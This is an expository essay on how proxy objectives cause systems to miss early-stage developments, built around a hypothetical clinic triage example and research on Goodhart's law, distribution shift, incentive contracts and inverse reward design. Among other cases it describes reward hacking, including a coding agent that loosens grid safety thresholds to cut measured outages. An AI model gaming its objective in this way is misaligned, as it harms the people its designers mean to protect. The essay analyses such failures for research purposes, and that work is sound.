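# Why systems that optimise proxy objectives miss new developments at an early stage

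## Proxy objectives, weak signals and new developments

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people, organisations or machines try to maximise in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Schools try to raise test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare when they set policy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* adds the examples of step counts for health and citation counts for good research. It also acknowledges that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to work out.

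Systems that optimise a proxy objective can miss new developments at an early stage. A new disease, a new kind of fraud or a new competitor usually starts small, and while it is small it may barely affect the proxy. By the time the proxy moves, the easiest moment to respond may have passed.

Research on why systems that optimise proxy objectives miss new developments early on, and on what would help, is spread across several fields. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, work on incomplete objectives. Machine-learning researchers study how models handle unfamiliar data, and statisticians study how soon an observer can tell a change from chance. Economists and management scholars have long studied institutions that use numerical measures to guide their decisions. These fields share few terms, and often use the same term to mean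 different things.

### Targets and proxies

The target is what a system's designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measured quantity that they build or reward the system to maximise instead. An optimising system is anything that selects its behaviour by its score on an objective, such as a trained model, a software agent that plans its actions, or a company with a bonus scheme. An attribute is a feature of the world that matters to the target and may or may not appear in the proxy.

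Neth uses a formal model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each attribute. True utility depends on all *n* attributes, while what Neth calls a subset proxy depends on only *k* < *n* of them. A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them wrongly, for instance by adding *x* and *y* when the true value is α*x* + β*y* and nobody knows the weights. Or it can measure something nobody cares about because it tends to correlate with something they do care about.

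The type of proxy affects how the score responds to a new development. If the development affects only an attribute that a subset proxy omits, it cannot change the score directly, however large it grows. If the proxy includes the attribute but gives it the wrong weight, the score can change, though perhaps far too little. A correlated proxy responds to the development for as long as the correlation lasts.

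The best-known warning that such correlations may not last comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on a 1970 study suggesting that the demand for money in Britain followed a stable statistical relation. The Bank used this result as one argument for giving up direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. According to Goodhart's *Whither Now?* (1997), broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) then grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relation broke down within a couple of years. Similar relations became unreliable in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the relation for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

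Goodhart turned that observation into a joking footnote in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first to refer to what became "Goodhart's law". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the law's first formulation as the claim that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down when someone uses it "for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a paraphrase in which "target" means the proxy, the number people aim at.

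Even the founding case is disputed. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, while Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to banks competing harder for deposits after the reform. Broad money still provided some information about inflation after the relation failed, since it surged before inflation did.

### The clinic example

In a hypothetical network of clinics that handles 10,000 visits a week, a triage system assigns each patient a provisional diagnosis. The managers score the system on the share of patients for whom it picks the correct diagnosis from a list of 50 known ones, which is normally 90%. This score is a proxy for the target, the health of the people the network serves. The score indirectly reflects one attribute of the target, whether patients recover, but omits another, whether doctors learn early that an unknown illness is spreading. This omission is a specification gap, which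 is an attribute or situation that matters to the target but that the proxy leaves out or gets wrong.

In an ordinary week, the system files about 400 visits as influenza-like illness, one patient shows a certain rare combination of symptoms, and 20 patients die. Then an illness appears that no doctor has described. It starts with 4 cases, and the number doubles every week. Every case shows the rare combination, and the system files every case as influenza-like illness. Of these patients, 2% die three weeks later.

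| Weekly count | Ordinary week | Added in week 1 | Added in week 4 | Added in week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 10,000 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| Filed as influenza-like | about 400 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| Rare symptom combination | 1 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| Deaths (expected) | 20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The first four patients raise the influenza-like count by 1% and the count of the rare combination from one to five. Deaths lag so far behind cases that in week 7, with 256 new cases, the illness adds on average less than one death to the usual twenty. The number of weeks each count needs to support a reliable alarm depends on how much it normally varies.

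### Weak signals and what resembles them

An early-stage development is a new kind of change that is still small in number or effect but may grow. A weak signal is evidence of such a change that is small compared with the ordinary variation in the data. A signal's strength therefore depends on the record it appears in. The same four patients are a weak signal in the count of influenza-like illness and a much stronger one in the count of the rare combination.

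The term "weak signal" comes from business strategy. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) observed that most of the firms surprised by the 1970s oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. A lack of such systems, which commentators had blamed for earlier corporate surprises, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. (Showing that the systems made firms less alert would require a comparison with firms that had none.) Ansoff graded signals by how much the manager knows. At first the manager has only a sense of threat or opportunity, then learns the source of the change, later the size and timing of its effects, and only after that the available responses. A firm that waits for full knowledge may have no time left to act on it.

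Later writers have not settled on one meaning of "weak signal", and a literature review, *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, calls for more conceptual clarity. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) follows the futures scholar Michel Godet in defining a weak signal as a factor of change that people can hardly perceive now but that will become a strong trend. Nobody can apply this definition in time, because whether a faint observation counts as a weak signal depends on what happens afterwards. Decision-makers need a definition that refers only to the data they have when they decide.

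Those data also contain noise and rare events of a known kind, both of which can look like the start of something new. Noise is the chance variation of a count around a steady average. For example, the clinics may report 385 influenza-like visits one week and 420 the next although nothing has changed. A rare event of a known kind has a real and specific cause, which a textbook may well describe, but it keeps occurring at about the same rate, like the one patient a week with the rare combination. A new development comes from a process that was not there before, and its rate need not stay constant.

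It can be impossible to tell the three apart from a single observation. In the first week of the new illness, five patients have the rare combination of symptoms. Four of them have the new illness and one does not, but their charts are the same for those symptoms. Only the run of cases over several weeks, or a test that someone thinks to order, can distinguish them. A run of cases can also mislead, since a contaminated batch of food, a cause doctors know well, might briefly produce the same cluster.

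Machine-learning researchers similarly distinguish outliers from cases that come from outside the data's distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that an input can differ sharply from most others simply because it comes from a thinly populated part of the same distribution, even though the distribution has not shifted. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car designed for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the design conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the model may fail to learn it because few training images show it. In their last case, the developers tune the training to get the highest score, which is a proxy, and the resulting model has not learned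 one particular sign. A driver would see the same failure in all three cases, although only the Chinese sign is new to the conditions the car was designed for.

New cases also differ in how new they look. Li and colleagues distinguish near cases, which resemble the known categories in some way, from far cases, which are more distinct. The invented illness is a near case because it looks enough like influenza for the triage system to classify it as influenza without difficulty.

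### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it now receives. The joint probability of the inputs *x*, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and the label or outcome *y*, such as the true diagnosis, can be factored in two ways: p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) p(*y*|*x*) = p(*y*) p(*x*|*y*). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the three classic kinds of shift by letting one factor change while the other stays fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the proportions of known groups change. Li and colleagues call the appearance of new categories semantic shift.

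| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The mix of inputs | The diagnosis that given inputs imply | More elderly patients come |
| Prior probability, or label | How common each diagnosis is | How each illness looks | Influenza season starts |
| Concept | The diagnosis that given inputs imply | The mix of inputs | Familiar symptoms come to have a different cause |
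| Sub-population | The shares of known groups | The pattern inside each group | A student district grows |
| Semantic | The set of possible diagnoses | The old diagnoses remain valid | An illness appears that is not among the 50 |

Researchers do not use the table's terms consistently. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), data stream researchers commonly call any such change "concept drift", while others reserve that term for a change in the relation between input and label.

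A prior probability shift occurs when a known illness becomes more common. This can be dangerous, but the correct diagnosis is still one of the system's options for every patient. A semantic shift occurs when a new illness appears. A classifier that must choose among 50 existing diagnoses will be wrong about every case of the new illness, however well its designers trained it, because the correct diagnosis is not one of its options.

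The new illness also fits more than one row. It barely changes the overall mix of inputs, as it accounts for only 4 of 10,004 visits. But among patients with the rare combination, the share with the new illness has risen from none to four in five within a week, so the relation between symptoms and cause has changed almost completely. An early-stage development can thus be a drastic shift in a tiny region of the data, which an average over all the data will hide.

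Records can shift even when the world has not changed. Hodge and colleagues include hardware and software faults among the causes of covariate shift, such as a camera that starts to blur or a module that reads Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius. A redesigned intake form could similarly make the rare combination look more frequent. The people who run a system can also cause a shift. In Goodhart's account of the 1970s, the reform changed how banks behaved, which changed the relation between money and income that the reform had relied on.

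### Five steps from event to response

Before a new development can change what an optimising system does, evidence of it has to pass five steps. In the clinics they look like this:

1. Someone records the evidence. A patient with mild symptoms who stays at home leaves no record, and neither does a symptom for which the intake form has no field.
2. The evidence stays in the system's internal description, meaning the categories and summaries from which it works. If the system keeps only the diagnosis code, "influenza-like" replaces the rare combination and the distinguishing detail is gone.
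3. The objective gives the evidence weight. Even if the managers learn that all four first diagnoses were wrong, the share of right ones falls only from 90% to about 89.96%.
4. Someone, or some procedure, compares the evidence with expectation. Five patients with the rare combination mean little to a doctor who does not know that one is normal.
5. Someone acts, for example by ordering a laboratory test, and has the authority and the budget to do so.

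Older schemes divide the path in similar ways. Hodge and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a chain of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In their scheme, monitoring runs alongside the chain and checks whether the designers' assumptions still hold, and a separate strategy is needed for responding to its alerts. Ansoff's version, as Ilmola and Kuusi present it, has three filters. The surveillance filter is the set of methods a firm uses to gather information, and the mentality filter is the set of mental models managers use to interpret it. The power filter operates when managers ignore or delay news of a change that would reduce their importance. Ansoff's filters are useful because they account for warnings that reach the right person but are not acted on, a possibility that the engineering description may obscure.

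A signal is missed if any one step fails, so small losses multiply. Suppose each of the five steps lets through four signals in five, independently of the others. Then about one signal in three reaches a response (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and making one step perfect raises this only to about two in five. Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If an organisation uses the same score to design the intake form, choose categories and allocate staff, an attribute that the score omits may be lost at several steps. Widening the filter at the first step also lets in irrelevant signals, as Ilmola and Kuusi point out, and people at later steps then have to sort them.

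## How an objective leaves a new development without weight

Designers leave attributes out of a proxy for different reasons. They may omit an attribute they know about because it seems minor or costs too much to include. The clinic managers know that patients hate long waits, but their score counts only correct diagnoses. Designers may also want to include an attribute but have no way to measure it. For example, in most years the managers can't measure how quickly the clinics would recognise an unknown illness, because none arrives. Or designers may not have thought of the attribute. If the new illness turned out to damage patients' hearing after a year, they would have had no reason to include hearing tests.

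More money can usually close a known gap, and a better instrument may close a gap in measurement. Neither helps with an attribute nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to pay for or measure.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) traces incomplete objectives to designer error, hard-to-measure sources of value and high engineering costs. But its model, which Neth also uses, represents every omission the same way, as an attribute the proxy does not depend on.

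### What optimisation does to an omitted attribute

In the model, true utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimising system changes the state step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

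If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, move the freed resources to an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score. The state would then not be final.

A toy case shows how much harm this can do. Suppose clinic staff divide 10 hours between assigning the 50 known diagnoses (*a* hours) and studying cases that seem to fit none of them (*b* hours). True utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before, and spending almost no time on either task is disastrous. The proxy includes only the first term, ln *a*.

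| *a* | *b* | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

Up to the even split, the proxy and utility rise together, so a manager who compared them would find the proxy reliable. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains about 0.01 and utility loses 4.6. The proxy can never exceed ln 10, or about 2.303, but utility falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

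Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the general condition for this. For every *u*, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have true utility of at least *u*, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This means roughly that a large enough change in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or leaves utility below *u*. If the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings true utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee. When the condition holds, it is usually because each attribute brings diminishing returns or takes more and more resources to increase.

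The theorem depends on the proxy staying fixed for ever, the system optimising it completely, and some omitted attribute being able to fall very far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that updating the proxy, or holding the omitted attributes constant, can restore the gains. The loss in their own example is real but much smaller than the theorem's wording suggests. A content-recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

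The model also assumes a complete list of attributes from the start and no uncertainty. Its harm comes from the system's own use of resources, whereas a new illness comes from outside. The theorem applies to the illness indirectly, through *b*. The illness has no effect on the score, and optimisation takes time away from the people who might have noticed it.

### When the loss is real

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. His example has the same structure as the toy case. Two attributes, *x* and *y*, cannot fall below zero. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. This lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 for a system that starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 for one that starts at (2, 2), because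 the floor limits the loss in *y* to 2 while *x* gains about 2.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot be what makes proxy optimisation harmful.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and many real harms are limited. The clinics, for example, cannot lose more patients than they have, but they could still lose many by neglecting unfamiliar cases.

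Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy cannot reach any of these states, because it pushes every omitted attribute to its floor. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

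Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a particular organisation, because people can argue about it with evidence. In the clinics, it would hold if a few doctors now follow up strange cases and losing all that work would outweigh any gain in routine accuracy. It would fail if nobody had ever done such work, since there would be nothing for optimisation to remove.

Neth also defines the loss from maximising a proxy instead of true utility, which a manager could use to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. In his example, the best state has utility of about 6.64, and maximising the proxy forgoes about 2.4 of that. Finding and maximising the true utility function is worthwhile if doing so uses up no more than the forgone amount. However, all these results concern the end of the process. They don't show how soon utility starts to fall, which someone worried about an early-stage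 development most needs to know.

### Omissions that are harmless for now

Some omissions do no harm, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a designer can rely on this. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher proxy value has the lower true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

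In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, a designer can omit details without making the proxy hackable if together they matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes.

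Almost no proxy meets this standard if the system can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random. For example, a system could flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. By changing the weight, it can produce any value between the two extremes. Suppose a third policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy by the true measure, but only as good as a 40% chance by the proxy. Then a 50% chance scores higher than the third policy on the proxy and lower on the true measure, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy avoids this only if the two measures rank every policy identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that do not remember an opening coin flip, and it still holds if the system considers only policies with nearly the best proxy score.

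When the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true measure. If no two policies have the same true value, at least one such proxy gives some policies the same value and otherwise ranks them as the true measure does.

In another version of the cleaning example, two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, the kitchen is worth 2, and the proxy counts all three equally. With these values, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy still ranks the pair higher. Skalse and colleagues present these as two separate cases, but they could equally be the same house at two different times, since the proxy and the robot are the same in both. A designer could check a proxy and correctly find that the details it omits are too small to matter, but that finding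 can stop being true if one of them grows.

Unhackability guarantees safety, but a proxy can be hackable without causing harm. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true objective rank any two policies in opposite ways, even if no realistic training process would find those policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing proxy would give such a policy a low score.

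### Why naming every attribute does not suffice

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a known missing attribute to a proxy may change very little. The paper studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates from the true utility function.

In the toy case, a proxy of 0.9999 ln *a* + 0.0001 ln *b* includes both attributes. With *a* + *b* = 10, it is still highest at *a* = 9.999 and *b* = 0.001, the last row of the table.

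Their theorem is about the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy that includes every attribute will drive true utility down to a given level or below exactly when at least one state on the frontier has utility that low. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both are still highest where the agent gives up all customer satisfaction to serve more meals.

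Cross and colleagues prove a more extreme result for objectives that match the true one almost everywhere. Suppose designers accept an objective only if it differs from the true one by more than a small tolerance in no more than a tiny share of sampled situations. However strict the check, some objective will pass it and still lead to the worst possible state when fully optimised. The proof constructs such an objective by adding a very thin spike to the true utility function at its worst point. A check that counts disagreements gives little weight to rare situations, however much is at stake in them, just as four wrong diagnoses barely change the clinics' score.

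The result shows only that such objectives exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked one is not particularly natural and that their model assigns no probability to it. The result is therefore a reason not to treat small average errors as proof of safety, but it does not justify predicting disaster.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective must contain. For a very capable system judged only by outcomes, they derive a minimum number of bits of the form *D*/*p*. *D* measures how far safe performance exceeds what a system would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. *p* is found by averaging, over possible environments, the probability that a capable system can bring about a given outcome if it tries, and then taking the highest average for any outcome. *D* is divided by *p* because any one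 safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so the designer in effect has to supply a long list of alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the total is prohibitively large, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that writes and runs software. This depends heavily on the inputs. If safe performance is 0.5 on their scale, an arbitrary objective yields 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. *D* grows only logarithmically as that 0.01 approaches zero, so a minimum of many terabytes requires a value extraordinarily close to zero. The basic theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about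 another.

Their qualitative argument is stronger than their numbers. In one scenario, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks a catastrophic blackout. Designers could easily forbid this after seeing it once, but they cannot list every such failure beforehand, and an early-stage development is a case nobody has seen yet.

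Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that errors in the objective are inevitable, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many cases open. They add that training data create a similar gap even when the objective is right, since a finite sample defines the objective for only some of the cases the system may meet. This is plausible, and the new illness would be among the undefined cases. They also conclude that severe harm is a plausible default under strong optimisation, but this requires assumptions about how large the errors are, which they acknowledge nobody can measure in advance.

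### Work that nobody can measure

Economists studied the measurement problem in employment contracts long before AI researchers encountered it in their own field. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of its examples, paying teachers based on pupils' test scores may improve basic skills but draw teachers' effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

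Suppose that a clinic doctor both diagnoses ordinary patients, which the managers can measure, and looks for anomalies, which they cannot. The managers pay a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α on measured diagnostic performance. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best bonus rate is:

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on diagnosis, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on anomalies. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the doctor does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much harder one task becomes when the doctor puts more effort into the other. The doctor's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

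The second term in the numerator reduces the bonus. If *C*₁₂ is zero, the tasks do not compete, and the managers can pay for diagnosis without affecting the search for anomalies. If the tasks compete, every increase in the bonus draws effort away from that search, which is not measured. With *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁, *C*₂₂ and *r*σ² all equal to 1, the best bonus rate is 0.5 when *C*₁₂ is zero, about 0.29 when it is 0.5, and about 0.08 when it is 0.9. The best rate is negative if the tasks compete and anomalies are valuable enough.

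The effect is strongest when an hour of either task is equally tiring. A doctor who willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, and does not mind how the hours are divided, will spend four of them on odd cases if the managers ask. Even the smallest bonus on diagnoses alone gives the doctor a reason to spend all 40 hours on diagnoses, and perhaps to work a few more. Holmström and Milgrom show that in such a case, if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract has no bonus at all.

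Looking for anomalies fits this model well, because it takes time from measured work and most weeks yields nothing a manager could count. But the model's solution of weakening the incentive relies on a worker who will do something useful without a bonus. Many doctors would look into a strange chart out of curiosity or professional duty. An optimising system that selects all of its behaviour by its score has no such motives, so weakening its incentive does not by itself make it search for anomalies.

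The algebra also assumes that the employer knows what the unmeasured task is and what it is worth, so it does not cover attributes that nobody has considered.

### Attributes that nobody had thought of

The standard way to represent uncertainty is to list every possible state of the world and give each a probability. Learning then means ruling states out or changing their probabilities. Someone unsure whether a patient has influenza or pneumonia has both on the list. But if they have never conceived of a third illness, they are unaware of it, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

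Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that a fixed list cannot represent this condition. They start from three requirements:

- A person who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they do not know.
- A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event.

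Each requirement seems reasonable, but together they conflict with the standard model. Suppose a doctor is unaware of the new illness. By the second requirement, the doctor is also unaware of being unaware of it. The first requirement, applied to this unawareness, then implies that the doctor does not know the statement "I do not know that I am unaware of the illness." By the third requirement, that statement is true in every state on the list. But standard models assume that people know whatever is true in all the states, so nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything.

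Dropping that assumption does not help much, because if people still know whatever follows from what they know, anyone who is unaware of one event knows nothing.

A triage system that applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to a list of 50 diagnoses can only redistribute probability among those 50. Four patients with unusual symptoms can make influenza less likely and pneumonia more likely, but they cannot raise the probability of an illness that isn't on the list. A fifty-first category for "something else" would let the system assign some probability to an unlisted illness. But applying Bayes' rule also requires an estimate of how likely the observed symptoms are under each diagnosis, and nobody can say what symptoms "something else" should produce.

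In "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a way to handle discovery. In their model, each state assigns one possible consequence to every available action. If a doctor can admit a patient or send them home, and in either case the patient may recover or die, there are four states. When the doctor discovers a third possible consequence of both actions, such as lasting hearing loss, there are nine states, five of which the doctor had not conceived of before.

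Ordinary Bayesian learning removes states and scales up the probabilities of those that remain, keeping their ratios. Karni and Vierø derive the reverse from assumptions about consistent choice. When new states are added, the old probabilities shrink but keep their ratios. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 60% chance of influenza, 30% of a cold and 10% of pneumonia. If the doctor then learns that a new illness exists and gives it a 10% chance, the others become 54%, 27% and 9%, still in the ratio 6:3:1.

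The rule keeps a discovery from changing unrelated beliefs. It is less convincing when the discovery casts doubt on the old records. If a quarter of the cases once filed as influenza were really the new illness, influenza was less common than doctors thought, and the estimated ratio of influenza to pneumonia should fall. A defender of the rule can reply that this change comes from evidence about past cases, which ordinary Bayesian learning can handle once the new illness is on the list, but in practice that evidence often arrives together with the discovery.

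The theory does not determine how much probability the new states should get; the 10% in the example is the doctor's judgement. It also does not explain how anyone notices that the list is too short. Both questions are very important for early detection.

### Inverse reward design as a reply

A designer can also prepare for unforeseen situations by building a system that does not take its objective literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume the designer chose it for a particular training environment, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in that environment but may be poor evidence for others.

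The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a goal. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a proxy that achieves this. The designer would also want it to avoid lava, but doesn't think about lava because the training grid contains none. The robot then has to cross a grid with lava. If the proxy gives lava no weight and the shortest path leads through it, a robot that maximises the proxy will take that path.

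Inverse reward design works backwards from the proxy to the objectives that could have led to it. For each candidate objective, the system calculates how well the proxy's behaviour in training would score if that candidate were the true objective. It compares this score with what other proxies could have achieved, assuming that designers are more likely to choose better proxies. It then uses Bayes' rule to assign each candidate a probability.

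A candidate objective that rewards walking on grass gets a low probability, because a designer with that aim is unlikely to have written this proxy. But candidates that differ only in their value for lava fit the evidence equally well, since the robot never touched lava in training, so the system stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. A system that took the proxy literally would treat lava as irrelevant because the proxy gives it no weight.

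The robot can be uncertain about the value of lava and still cross it. Suppose each lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. A shortcut crosses two of these squares, and the way around loses 4 points in extra steps. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the shortcut. A robot that maximises its worst-case score goes around, because the shortcut could lose 20 points.

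Planning of this kind is risk-averse. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes doing it by maximising the worst-case reward, either for each state or for a whole path, or by comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests the approach in four versions of the grid. In two of them, the robot has a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In the other two, the designer has built no indicator for lava, and the robot must work from raw observations. The risk-averse robot still avoids the lava in these harder versions. This is encouraging evidence that a system can respond to something its designer never named, although the test uses a small grid where the lava stays in one place and the robot can walk around it.

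The clinics cannot avoid an illness that their patients already have. Risk-averse planning might stop the triage system from confidently sending these patients home, but it would not by itself lead the system to order the test that identifies the illness. It would also make the system cautious about every harmless novelty, such as a new brand of thermometer or an unusual but healthy patient, because uncertainty about the value of something new does not indicate whether it is good or bad.

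Inverse reward design also needs input in which the new thing looks different. In the harder grids, the designer had no word for lava, but the raw observations still distinguished it from dirt. If the robot's sensor gave identical readings for both, the robot would apply the value it learned for dirt to lava, with no added uncertainty, and walk into it. A triage system that receives only diagnosis codes has the same problem, so it has no more reason for caution about the first patients with the new illness than about patients with influenza.

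## How limited attention and training discard what the objective does not need

When time, storage or computing power is limited, reducing each patient's chart to a diagnosis code may well serve the objective best, even though it hides unusual symptoms. Economists have worked out what a person with limited attention should ignore, and machine-learning researchers have worked out what an agent can leave out of its model of the world. Both groups assume that the data exist, so their work doesn't cover data that nobody collects.

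### Dividing a limited capacity

The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory of rational inattention in a 2003 paper. *Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2009) describes Sims's constraint as a limit on how many bits of information a person can process in a given period. A rational person uses that capacity where it improves decisions most.

Suppose a decision depends on several independent quantities, each normally distributed with its own variance *s*. The objective penalises the squared error in the estimate of each quantity, multiplied by a weight *w*. Someone who knows nothing about a quantity beyond its distribution expects a penalty of *ws*. Each bit spent on the quantity halves the standard deviation of what remains uncertain, so *b* bits reduce the penalty to *ws*/4ᵇ. The best division leaves the same penalty, θ, on every quantity that gets any bits at all:

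*b* = max(0, ½ log₂(*ws*/θ))

θ takes whatever value makes the bits add up to the capacity. With three quantities and a capacity of three bits, it is 1:

| *ws* | Bits | Penalty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third quantity gets no bits, because a small amount of attention to it would reduce the penalty only half as much as the same amount added to either of the others. It stays at zero until total capacity exceeds four bits. Xavier Gabaix's 2014 model of sparse attention has a similar cut-off. In that model, attending to each variable is a burden, so the decision-maker completely ignores variables that matter too little.

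A new development is likely to fall below the cut-off, because both its past variance and its weight are low. In the clinics, if visits arrive independently, the weekly count of influenza-like illness has a variance of about 400, and that of the rare symptom combination about 1. If both counts have a weight of 1 and θ is 4, the influenza-like count gets about 3.3 bits and the rare combination gets none. When the new illness raises the rare count from one to five, the variance estimate should rise too, but nobody can revise it without looking at the count.

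The proxy can also give a quantity the wrong weight. Suppose the third quantity in the table has a variance of 0.5 and a weight of 1 in the proxy, but a weight of 100 in the target. Ignoring it then produces a loss of 50 in the target, compared with 0.5 in the proxy, and the best division of the three bits would give it almost two. Models of rational inattention usually exclude this kind of mistake. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) point out in *Learning Through Noticing* that these models assume people know what is worth attending to, so the effort of attending limits the losses from inattention.

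### Channeled attention

*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) drops that assumption. In its framework, people use their own model of the world to decide what to notice, and that model may rule out the truth.

A sufficient attentional strategy combines a rule for what to notice with a rule for how to act on it, and the person using it expects it to serve them as well as any other strategy. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that attention takes almost no effort, so people ignore only what they consider useless, and concentrate on minimal strategies, in which people ignore all of it.

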